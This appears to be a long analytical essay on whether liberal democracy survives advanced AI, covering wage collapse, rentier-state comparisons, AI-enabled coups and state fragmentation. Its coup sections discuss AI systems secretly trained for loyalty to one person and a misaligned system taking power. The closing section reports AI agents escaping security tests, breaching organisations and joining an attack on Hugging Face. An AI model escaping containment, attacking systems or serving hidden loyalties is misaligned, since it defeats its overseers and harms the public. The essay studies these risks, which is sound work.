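Economists disagree about which outcome is more likely. *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, by the journalist Dorrell, describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough to leave people other work. In the model, wages collapse if AI eventually does every task. They can collapse even sooner if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers then compete for too few jobs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes Matthew Barnett's guess that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence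 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. One of his reasons is that people can't work for less than the price of their food, a limit AI doesn't have.

Another economist, Daniel Susskind, expects people to keep preferring human artists and teachers, and to want humans involved in medicine and politics for moral reasons. Tacit knowledge may also slow automation, a barrier Drago discusses in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers but doubt that anyone will pay for them, because a government with no use for educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

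Even good wages would not preserve all of workers' bargaining power. If a care worker earns $900 an hour and a machine that can do the same work costs $1,000 an hour, replacing a striking worker costs the care home only an extra $100 an hour. Comparative advantage could therefore protect people's incomes, and the taxes they pay, much better than it protects the leverage they get from striking.

Hanson suggests that people without wages might live on savings. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable, though, so the example gives more reason to worry about citizens' influence than about their standard of living.

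### Culture and the state

Ideas have always depended on people to survive, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without human help. They give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed users a volatile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. That case did little damage. The argument about culture matters for democracy because elections are only as independent as voters' opinions, but it is the hardest part of the theory to test.

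A government funded by taxes on wages depends on its citizens' work, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also relies on soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and on judges and officials who use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could take over much of this work, and governments would have good reasons to let it, including lower costs and rivalry with other states.

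Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes might then "persist formally but become less meaningful". A minister would still sign each law, but AI systems would have proposed it, drafted it and explained the existing law to the minister. Ministers would lose control if they could neither recognise bad advice from AI systems nor manage without them. Relying on AI is not in itself a loss of control, because ministers already rely on advisers who know more than they do.

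### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can do harm as easily as it can correct problems. States now regulate markets, but the paper cites the tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

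Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because every limit means giving up some profit or military advantage, and countries that refused to adopt it would pull ahead. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

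Jedlička (August 2026) objects in a reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing would organise to resist, which could slow or even reverse the adoption of AI. Their resistance could also cause serious conflict before the most advanced AI arrived. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of rupture, which people bring about because they expect the technology.

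This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they give much more attention to the pressures against doing so. Jedlička, however, does not show that resistance would succeed, and automation would weaken strikes and protests. If both sides are right, resistance has its best chance early, while employers and governments still need people.

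### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine base their argument on rentier states, which live on income, such as oil revenue, that they can collect without the work or consent of most citizens. They argue that powerful organisations invest in people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government with enough oil has much less need to tax its citizens, and many such governments have neglected them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies, and they call this the intelligence curse.

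Proponents of this view think AI would weaken citizens' leverage more than oil wealth does. Oil can run out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries that employ people. Oil states also need human officials and soldiers, whom AI and robots might eventually replace. Even a government that wanted to be generous to its citizens would face competition from foreign rivals that could spend the same money on better AI.

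Norway is a counterexample, with great oil wealth, a strong democracy and a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it discovered oil, and that few countries are so well governed. That is a large concession, because the liberal democracies whose survival is in question already have elections and courts. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, a Norwegian leader needs a majority no matter who pays the taxes. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and the state still needs Norwegians as police, soldiers and officials. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the state no longer needed its people for anything.

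In some Gulf monarchies, fear of revolt led rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine do not expect fear of revolt to protect people under AI. Rulers could withdraw the benefits later. They might also be able to detect and stop almost any revolt if they commanded what Bullock, Hammond and Krier call a "Despotic Leviathan", a state with AI-powered reach into society.

As a remedy, Drago and Laine favor building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and spreading control of it widely. They argue that societies can choose which technologies to build. This argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that competition forces companies and states to adopt whatever works best, unless AI that assists people also turns out to be more competitive than AI that replaces them.

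### Five channels from automation to autocracy

For a broader survey, von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracies arose and why they lasted. The review identifies five channels through which advanced AI could weaken them:

- Governments would have less need for mass armies and educated workers, and so less reason to give ordinary people political rights.
- Autocrats could process information and make decisions better, which has been one of their main weaknesses.
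- The least scrupulous leaders could gain the most, because they would deploy AI with the least care.
- Military AI could make autocrats harder to overthrow.
- Greater inequality could give the rich more to lose from redistribution, and therefore from democracy.

Von Knebel considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats, and automated armies and cheaper repression add to them. Better information for autocrats would mainly help existing dictatorships compete and would not by itself make a democracy decay from within. It might help dictatorships less than it seems if Hayek was right about the limits of central planning.

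Some evidence in the review counts against this view. Economic growth seems to make democracies less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but it doesn't protect them once the slide has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that start to slide avoid a breakdown. Cheap autonomous drones might keep governments afraid of their citizens but would also arm terrorists. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

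### A state that stops living on wages

An imaginary country can show how much leverage citizens might lose without any change to the constitution. At the start, taxes on wages supply 60% of its government's revenue, which is between the shares Dorrell reports for taxes on employment in Britain (46%) and America (67%). Ten years later, taxes on AI profits supply 75%, the share that Drago and Laine give for oil in Saudi Arabia. The largest AI company pays a third of the tax on AI profits throughout.

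| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Revenue from taxes on AI profits | 2% | 35% | 75% |
| Revenue from other taxes | 38% | 30% | 19% |
| Yearly revenue lost if all workers strike for a month | 5% | about 3% | 0.5% |
| Yearly revenue lost if a third of workers' wage taxes go unpaid | 20% | about 12% | 2% |
| Yearly revenue lost if the largest AI company does not pay | under 1% | about 12% | 25% |

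At the start, a general strike costs the government 5% of its yearly revenue and does far more damage by stopping trains, hospitals and factories. Smaller strikes can work too. American dockworkers recently won protection against fully automated machines, though not the total ban on automated equipment they wanted, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months. A tax revolt would be hard to organise where employers deduct the tax, but no government could ignore the loss of a fifth of its income. Voters can replace the government in an election, and human officials will carry out the new government's policies.

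**By year five**, a dockers' strike no longer closes an automated port, although nurses and electricians can still cause serious disruption. The largest AI company has as much power over the budget as a third of the workforce. Elections have become the citizens' best tool, and Boix expects rich democracies to use it. Parties that compete for votes have a reason to respond to new hardships, and the rich may mind taxes less as they get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them. But Boix thought the most likely outcome was that AI would leave highly skilled work to people, so his reassurance applies best to a milder change than this one.

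Drago and Laine doubt that voters could do much to reduce inequality. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions came from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague and almost never from deliberate political choice. Voters did help build welfare states, but at a time when employers still needed workers.

Voters would also need the owners of AI to pay taxes. The government does not own the AI systems as it might own an oilfield, so it still has to bargain with its main taxpayers, which are now a few companies. If those companies can easily move their computing abroad, they can tolerate democracy because voters cannot take much from them. If data centres and power stations tie them to the country, voters can tax them more heavily, but the owners then have a stronger reason to oppose democracy. Heavy taxes could also reduce national income.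 Dorrell describes a study by researchers at the International Monetary Fund of a 15% tax on capital income in Britain, in which many households came out ahead but the country lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised. Agreement is possible, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a special tax on AI companies.

**By year ten**, a month-long general strike costs the government half a percent of its revenue. A tax revolt is almost useless, and if most people live on a state income, the government can threaten to withhold it. The largest AI company can withhold a quarter of the budget, about four times what all the country's workers pay in wage taxes. Revenue may have grown so much that a comfortable income for everyone costs the government relatively little, but citizens would have few ways to insist on that income if the government decided to stop paying it.

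Citizens would still have elections, and the new tax system would not stop them from voting out a government. If the police, soldiers and officials are mostly human and obey the law, the country could resemble a richer Norway, and a new government could raise taxes on the AI companies. Even under the same constitution, a new government could do little if the police and civil service were AI systems controlled by its predecessor or a company. By about year five, while they can still back their demands with a strike, citizens would be wise to settle who receives the profits from AI and who commands automated police.

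## The view that control of superintelligent AI ends the balance of power

The citizens of that imaginary country lost their leverage over ten years, and for the first five they could still strike. Other writers expect the loss to be much faster. They argue that whoever first controls superintelligence could become stronger than everyone else combined, and that no election, court or army could then make them give way.

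### Dickens's argument

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Dickens (2026) argues that the rule of law, limits on government and the vote all depend on a balance of power, in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. If a general ignores parliament, other generals can oppose him, and the police can act against a company that ignores a court. A person who controlled a superintelligence could defeat the other generals and the police. Dickens concludes that the normal result would be a de facto global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built the system.

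In the essay's example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the AI defeats them. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over the system, DARPA can refuse, and Congress has even fewer means of enforcement than the president. The constitution might stay in force and people might go on voting, but only as long as the head of the programme allowed it.

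Dickens assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. Much work on AI safety tries to prevent systems from pursuing their own goals, but success would not help here, because the system's obedience is what makes the head of the programme dangerous. To support the claim that a superintelligence could defeat an army, Dickens mostly refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about how a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity, and holds that the same arguments apply to an aligned one. The arguments may not transfer perfectly, because an AI that acts for a human ruler depends on that person's orders, and the police can arrest a person who tries to seize power too early.

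The takeover might involve no fighting. One reader of the essay replied that a superintelligence could manipulate voters and property owners so well that its controller would get any political result without breaking a law. Institutions would then have full legal continuity without functional continuity. Other readers answered that several superintelligences might police one another's persuasion, and that it may be easier to persuade people of things they would want on reflection than of arbitrary goals.

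### The two exceptions

Dickens allows that democracy might survive if AI improved slowly and if, at every step, many parties controlled it and the new generation was too weak to overpower all the existing copies of the last one. Suppose one laboratory runs 1,000 copies of a new system while everyone else runs 50,000 copies of the old one. If a new copy is as strong as ten old ones, the rest of the world is still five times stronger than the laboratory. If it is as strong as a hundred, the laboratory is twice as strong as the rest of the world. Both comparisons make the crude assumption that the strength of copies adds up.

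Dickens is pessimistic about meeting the first condition. The best models need supercomputers, the hardware gets more expensive with each generation, and developers have strong reasons to keep their systems to themselves. Spreading powerful AI widely would also give more people the chance to misuse it, and Dickens thinks this risk probably outweighs the benefit.

Democracy might also survive if the superintelligence refused any order that violated people's civil liberties. A small group would still decide how to train the system, so the public would have to supervise that group before it became too powerful to supervise. Dickens imagines laws that require developers to let auditors inspect their training and to steer the AI towards valuing liberal democracy, but admits that it is far from obvious how such laws would work or who would enforce them.

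An AI like this would also have to be incorrigible on this point, meaning that nobody could retrain it to drop its commitment to democracy or to fix a mistake in that commitment. A reader suggested first building a correctable AI researcher and asking it to design the incorrigible system. Another reader pointed out that people would then have to trust the AI researcher. Dickens's second exception therefore describes a good outcome more than it gives a plan for reaching one. AI systems that merely refused to help with a coup could still be useful long before superintelligence.

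### Seizing power without helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI could do the work of the thousands of people a coup once required, a very small group could attempt one. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to hold the capital and officials to carry out orders. Any of them could refuse, stall or warn somebody. The argument does not depend on an AI beating an army.

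A plot that needs fewer people is much harder to stop from within. If each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that everyone goes along is about 0.6% for a plot that needs 100 people and 77% for one that needs five. Large coups succeed more often than this suggests, because real plotters choose their allies carefully and soldiers often do what the soldiers beside them do.

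Soldiers and police restrain a government even when they obey it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups that supply its security forces, because those forces could overthrow it or let someone else do so. A government with automated forces would not have this constraint.

Replacing people with AI systems would matter less if the systems were loyal to the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a head of state or a company's chief executive could instead make them loyal to one person. That loyalty might be open, or someone with access to training might hide it so that the systems seemed law-abiding until that person needed them. They also worry that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could plan and prepare with help that nobody else could match.

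Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, develops the point about loyalty in a 2026 interview by Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and civil servants who doubt that a surveillance programme is lawful often carry it out slowly. A leader depends on hundreds or thousands of people who can push back. Developers could build AI to obey completely, and leaders may come to expect this, since nobody expects a gun or a computer to object. Davidson sees an early version of this logic in DOGE, Elon Musk's drive to remove inefficiencies from the American civil service. He expects AI to look cheaper than officials, but thinks governments should replace them only with systems that do not obey every instruction.

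Copies of one AI model would also behave alike, so they would probably all obey an order or all refuse it, whereas each human official can decide separately whether to object. The outcome would then depend heavily on how one developer had trained the model and on who could change that training.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that such a coup could come from insiders who plant hidden instructions in a country's automated forces, leaders who already hold office, or companies that build a new automated force. Power could also shift without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use unreleased AI systems, describes how a company could gradually gain political power as governments come to depend on its AI for critical strategic work.

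A comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with the takeover and would have few people left to control it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but citizens would lose their government whether the plotter or the AI took power.

### How the argument depends on pace

Being first matters only if the gap is large. Suppose two developers improve along the same path, the leader is L months ahead, and capability doubles every D months. The leader has then had L/D more doublings, so its capability is 2 to the power L/D times the follower's.

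| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a steady four-month lead can remain twice as capable as its follower for years. The danger comes when progress speeds up. If the leader's doubling time falls to one month, and the follower's does the same four months later, the leader's capability doubles four times in those four months while the follower's doubles once. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 16, although the lead is still four months.

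If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio of the leading economy's size to the follower's keeps rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two economies that follow the same growth path, with size e to the power t² at time t, but with one a single unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2.

In the interview, Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at perhaps 50%. He worries most about software, because a company could improve its algorithms on the machines it already has without outsiders noticing, whereas new chips and data centres take months or years to build and the public can watch the construction. He thinks software improvements might compress ten years of progress into one, but considers it about equally likely that bottlenecks would prevent this. A tenfold speed-up would cut a four-month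 doubling time to about twelve days, so a four-month lead would amount to about ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand.

### Why capability is not military power

These ratios indicate how quickly a gap could open, but not how large a gap would decide a conflict. One common measure of AI is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A system that can do sixteen-hour tasks does not give its owner an army sixteen times as strong as that of a rival whose system can do one-hour tasks. Benchmark scores are worse for this purpose because they stop at 100%. Two systems that both score 98% might differ greatly on harder tasks.

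Military power also depends on the quantity of equipment. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models competition between two economies and tracks the quality of their AI separately from how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In a shorter summary with the same title, Sytsma notes that a follower can catch up in quality and still lag in use and hardware. Likewise, a country that leads in AI quality may have few drones and no factory to make more.

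How much an advantage in AI matters also depends on the kind of conflict. A country with a few nuclear missiles on submarines can deter a far richer enemy, so even a very large lead in AI might not overcome that deterrent. In a cyberattack, a small lead might be enough if it revealed one serious flaw in the enemy's command network.

Defenders have some time because weapons take longer to build than software takes to improve, but a plotter who could take over existing weapons would not have to wait. A sudden break in the balance of power therefore seems most likely in a country that has already automated much of its armed forces, and much less likely in one where people still fly the aircraft and guard the bases.

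### The comparison with nuclear weapons

One reader replied to Dickens that democracies already live with an overwhelmingly powerful weapon, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not take over. The history supports this. The army controlled the bombs and the aircraft, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to rule the world. Harry Truman, who commanded them, still had to win an election in 1948.

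But an atomic bomb cannot police a city, collect taxes or design a better bomb, so having one did not reduce Truman's need for soldiers and officials, who would not have obeyed him if he had ignored the election. The AI that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe could do much of the work of soldiers and officials. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that inventing a weapon does not make its inventors rulers, but it is a weak guide to a technology that could replace a ruler's staff.

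The American monopoly also lasted long enough for people to think about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine nuclear history unfolding at ten times the speed. The first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and in the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy has twenty minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

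American leaders' restraint in the late 1940s deserves some weight, since it shows that people with a temporary advantage do not always press it. But other countries were safe partly because American leaders chose not to use their advantage, which fits Dickens's complaint that everyone's freedom would depend on such a choice.

### Whether a government would step in first

The same reader expected officials to notice that a laboratory was close to decisive power and to take control before it got there. This would be easy early on, because a laboratory needs electricity, chips and staff, and the police can shut an undefended data centre.

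Officials would have to notice in time. Davidson sees a real possibility that companies in an intelligence explosion would devote most of their computing power to their own research. The most capable systems could then remain unreleased, available only to a few hundred or a few thousand people. He points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company held back from wide release because it was so good at hacking. Holding back a dangerous system is reasonable, but the public then knows less about what the company can do.

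Delay matters more as progress speeds up. A government might need six months to find out what is happening, agree on a response and get it past the courts. In that time, the laboratory's systems would become nearly three times as capable if their capability doubled every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. A government that depended on the laboratory for intelligence work or cyber defence might also hesitate to close it.

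The laboratory might hand over control willingly. The reader thought most organisations likely to build such a system would do so, and cited Anthropic's Glasswing project, which aims to repair software vulnerabilities instead of exploiting them. The project is some evidence about the company's culture, but an attempt to seize power with today's systems would fail anyway. It is harder to predict how people would behave if they expected to succeed.

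Even a prompt and lawful intervention would solve only part of the problem. Dickens thinks a government is more likely to take the first superintelligence from a private company, on the pretext of national security, than to develop it itself. Whoever directed the government's project would then be in the same position as the DARPA official in the example. Intervention protects a country from its laboratories, but it makes a self-coup by the president easier unless control of the system is divided among people who do not all answer to the president. Like Bostrom, the reader who raised the objection worried about people outside the United States, who would have no say in what the American government did.

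### Whether several developers would stay level

If several developers had AI of similar strength, none could defeat the rest, and Dickens's balance of power would survive. Staying level would get harder as AI improved faster. A developer one month behind the leader would face a system only 1.2 times as capable as its own if capability doubled every four months, but nearly six times as capable if it doubled every twelve days.

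Followers can copy the leader's technology, however, which is usually quicker than inventing their own. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, presents this as the best objection to the idea that one country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, built on training techniques from American companies. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI the leader sells, and take apart any robot it exports. The leader could stop this only with a large, well-coordinated effort, which would mean giving up profitable sales.

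A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so if a leader advanced at a hundred times the normal speed, ideas would not leak a hundred times faster to compensate. This is convincing for knowledge that travels through people, but less so if the followers' AI systems do the copying. Even then, a leader that kept its best systems to itself would give them little to copy.

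Trade also limits what one country can do alone. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought estimates that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States may be able to reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

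Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment eroded the lead. In others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without an intelligence explosion, because the leader kept reinvesting its profits in more hardware. Followers did far better if they acted while the gap was small. The model covers economic rather than military power and assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and reliably does what its owners want, so the results support treating lasting dominance as a real possibility but don't establish how likely it is.

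Davidson expects a few very large AI projects in the United States and perhaps one in China. He wants America's allies to bargain for access while they still have something to offer, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. He suggests giving allied governments a "kill switch" that could disable American data centres if Washington cut off their access. He argues that this would make both sides safer, because the United States would have no reason to break the agreement and its allies would not have to fear that it might.

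A bargain like that would restore a balance between governments, but it would not protect citizens from their own government. The Soviet Union and the United States deterred each other for forty years, and for nearly all of that time Soviet citizens could not vote their rulers out. Three rival AI companies in one country would not protect its voters either if all three had to obey the same president.

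## The view that governments fall behind and authority passes to others

Unlike those who fear a seizure of power, some writers worry that nobody will end up firmly in charge, because companies, cities and private groups will adopt AI much faster than governments do. This could happen without anyone planning it. Courts, agencies and legislatures would stay open under the same constitution, but people would increasingly rely on private bodies to provide security, set safety rules and settle disputes.

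### The narrow corridor

Much of this argument builds on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), a history of liberty by Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists who trace democracy to elites' fear of revolt. They call the state Leviathan, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes did in 1651. An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a despotic Leviathan is a strong state that nobody outside it can restrain. Liberty exists in the narrow corridor between the two, where a capable state governs a society organised well enough to control it.

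Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares Switzerland with Afghanistan in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the foundation. Both countries have mountains and strong local loyalties, which make central rule difficult. The Swiss built a federal state that enforces the law, while Afghanistan's weak state let the Taliban impose order by force. Hammond concludes that weakening the state does not in itself make people freer.

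Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model the corridor mathematically as a contest between elites and society. Elites build the state's capacity, which makes the country more productive but also helps them control everyone else. Society can respond by building its own capacity for collective action. The result depends on where the two sides start. A side that is far behind has little reason to invest in a contest it will probably lose, so the gap widens. If the sides are evenly matched, both have reason to keep investing, and both grow stronger.

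Staying in the corridor therefore takes constant effort. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. As a Cato Institute review explains, new problems lead people to demand more of the state, and they then need more power of their own to control it. When European governments expanded during the last century's economic depression and conflict, Hayek predicted the end of liberty. In getAbstract Journal's *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, one of the two argues that liberty survived because citizens watched the larger state more closely.

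Catalyst's *Book Review* objects that Acemoglu and Robinson's book never properly defines society and expects citizens to keep up with a growing state indefinitely. The complaint is fair, and it becomes more serious if the state or private companies suddenly speed up. The original balance between state and society took centuries to develop. According to MIT News, Acemoglu and Robinson place parts of Europe at the entrance to the corridor in 511, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman administration with the Franks' political customs, 700 years before Magna Carta.

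### Officials, agencies and voters

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that could watch everyone cheaply might become despotic. If private groups adopted AGI before the government did, officials might be unable to see what those groups were doing, and therefore unable to tax or regulate them. They examine how these pressures could affect the decisions of individual officials, the structure of agencies, and the channels by which citizens are heard.

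Officials have some discretion in how they apply a rule. American drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, which is illegal, but the police usually ignore it. Tesla designed a test version of its self-driving software to do the same in some conditions, and in 2022 the company recalled the feature after the federal road-safety regulator raised concerns. If AI-monitored cameras caught every human driver too, the law would become much harsher without anyone amending it, because citizens would lose the leniency that had made it tolerable.

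Automation can also make government fairer. American tax authorities audit many low earners who claim a tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Better AI could consider a claimant's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. Replacing crude software with AI therefore benefits citizens most, while the greatest risk comes from replacing officials who would have used good judgement.

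AI may also change how agencies are organized. Many still rely on officials who deal with the public directly, but in what Bullock and colleagues call system-level bureaucracies, software designed by a small group makes the routine decisions. With AGI, an entire agency could be a single system that runs as many copies of itself as the work requires. It might be faster, cheaper and more consistent than any human office. But unless the government divides control of the system, very few people would make the decisions. Nobody can punish an AI system as they would an official, and a mistake in a model that many agencies share could affect all of them at once.

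Citizens might express their views through "digital twins", AI models of their individual opinions that could respond to thousands of proposals they have no time to read. Bullock and colleagues think it reasonable to use a twin as a proxy if it represents a person's interests accurately in 99% of cases. Even then, in a country of a million voters, the twins would cast 10,000 wrong votes. Random errors would nearly cancel out, but if all the twins ran on one model and erred in the same direction, they could reverse a result of 505,000 to 495,000. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who delegate their political opinions lose the chance to take part in democracy themselves.

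Governments could lose authority because officials can regulate only what they can measure, and AI would help people hide transactions, invent identities and arrange their finances in ways that nobody can untangle. Even honest activity could overwhelm regulators if billions of AI agents were acting for their users. Bullock and colleagues recommend better privacy technology, human oversight of automated agencies, and local experiments with new forms of government. But encryption that protects citizens from a despotic state can also help people evade taxes when the state is weak. Bullock and colleagues propose letting authorities break privacy in defined circumstances, which is sensible but assumes a state strong enough to use that power and restrained enough not to abuse it.

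### Hammond's claim about regime change

Hammond makes the stronger claim in a later list, *Ninety-five theses on AI*, that technological transitions cause regime changes. He thinks an intelligence explosion would probably bring state collapse or regime change even in the best case. Long before that, he thinks, the rapid spread of AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning would probably be enough to destabilise most American institutions.

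His explanation starts with transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they comply. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because hiring employees is often cheaper than negotiating a separate contract for every task. In *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. People could in principle bargain with every factory that pollutes their air, but having one government tax the factories is much cheaper. If AI made bargaining, monitoring and enforcement very cheap, private bodies could take over many jobs that only governments can do economically today. For example, they might certify food and workplaces through continuous automated checks or settle a commercial dispute in an afternoon.

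Cheap monitoring does not by itself favour private bodies over the state, but Hammond expects two other factors to weaken liberal governments relative to everyone else. First, constitutional rights restrict governments more than companies. If AI made lie detectors almost perfectly reliable, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an American suspect from having to take a test, while an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. Second, the private sector adopts new technology faster.

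The evidence Hammond cites is more mixed than his conclusion. He cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the bureaucracy grew. Easier monitoring strengthened the state in that case, so his prediction depends mainly on governments adopting AI late or respecting limits that companies do not face.

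Some people would welcome a smaller role for government. *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay by a self-described classical liberal, treats the state as a tragic necessity. It raises the possibility that AI could one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow a different kind of civilisation. But customers of a private authority usually can't vote to change the rules, as citizens can, and can only leave. A family that disliked its gated community's surveillance could move out if it could afford to. People's access to the functions governments now perform would therefore depend on their wealth, unlike their right to vote.

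### Ride-hailing and the printing press

Hammond uses the taxi trade as a small-scale example in the third essay of *AI and Leviathan*. Cities once licensed cabs and drivers because passengers could not judge a stranger's car before getting in. Uber and Lyft matched riders with drivers by phone, tracked every journey and collected ratings, which gave passengers much of the assurance that licensing had provided. In markets like New York, Hammond reports, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. He describes this as a shift in governance from a public commission to competing private platforms.

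New York kept its authority over ride-hailing platforms, even though they changed the market before the city could respond. Its taxi commission licenses Uber drivers as well as taxi drivers, and in 2018, seven years after Uber arrived, the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers. But the platforms had obvious offices, cars and drivers for the city to regulate. A city might find it much harder to recover control over AI agents that operated from abroad.

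Hammond's larger comparison is to the printing press. He expects widely available AI to have effects at least as great. He notes that the English Civil War began about two centuries after the invention of printing, but just as the output of printed books was taking off. Print made it easier for religious dissenters to find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament challenged the authority of the Crown. Royal control of the press collapsed in the early 1640s, and by 1649 Parliament's supporters had executed the king.

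Printing probably made the conflict easier to start and harder to contain, but disputes over taxes, religion and Scotland also drove it. Presses had operated in England since the 1470s without bringing down the monarchy. The aftermath is also some evidence against fragmentation because, as Hammond says, printing helped rulers keep records, collect taxes and build the modern nation-state. The case suggests that a new information technology can bring decades of disorder and a stronger state may follow.

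Hammond also uses "regime change" broadly enough to include industrialisation, and he calls the taxi story a regime change in miniature. Yet Britain industrialised without a legal break, because Parliament reformed itself through ordinary Acts. So even if every great technology changes the regime in Hammond's sense, it need not cause a legal break. The functional change can also be for the better, as it was for the British workers who gained the vote.

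### The 2023 scenario so far

In September 2023 Hammond set out a timeline for the United States that assumed its government would hardly change. He called it informed speculation. Between 2024 and 2027, AI would automate much routine office work, science would begin to speed up, and a few AI agents would escape onto the internet and infect computers. Governments would rush to nationalise computing. AGI would become possible by about 2029, and job losses in office work would grow. From 2032, regulators would lose track of the economy, tax revenue would fall, and lawsuits written with AI would overwhelm the courts and push disputes into private arbitration. After 2040, some cities would become company towns, and large parts of the country would be lawless.

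By October 2026, events had come close to some of the early steps in Hammond's scenario. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious program from one model had run on 15 systems. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face after breaking out of a security test. These agents came from companies' own tests, whereas Hammond imagined leaked systems. No general rush to nationalise computing followed. Office automation looks roughly on schedule. McKinsey reported in August that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, though the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings had not risen.

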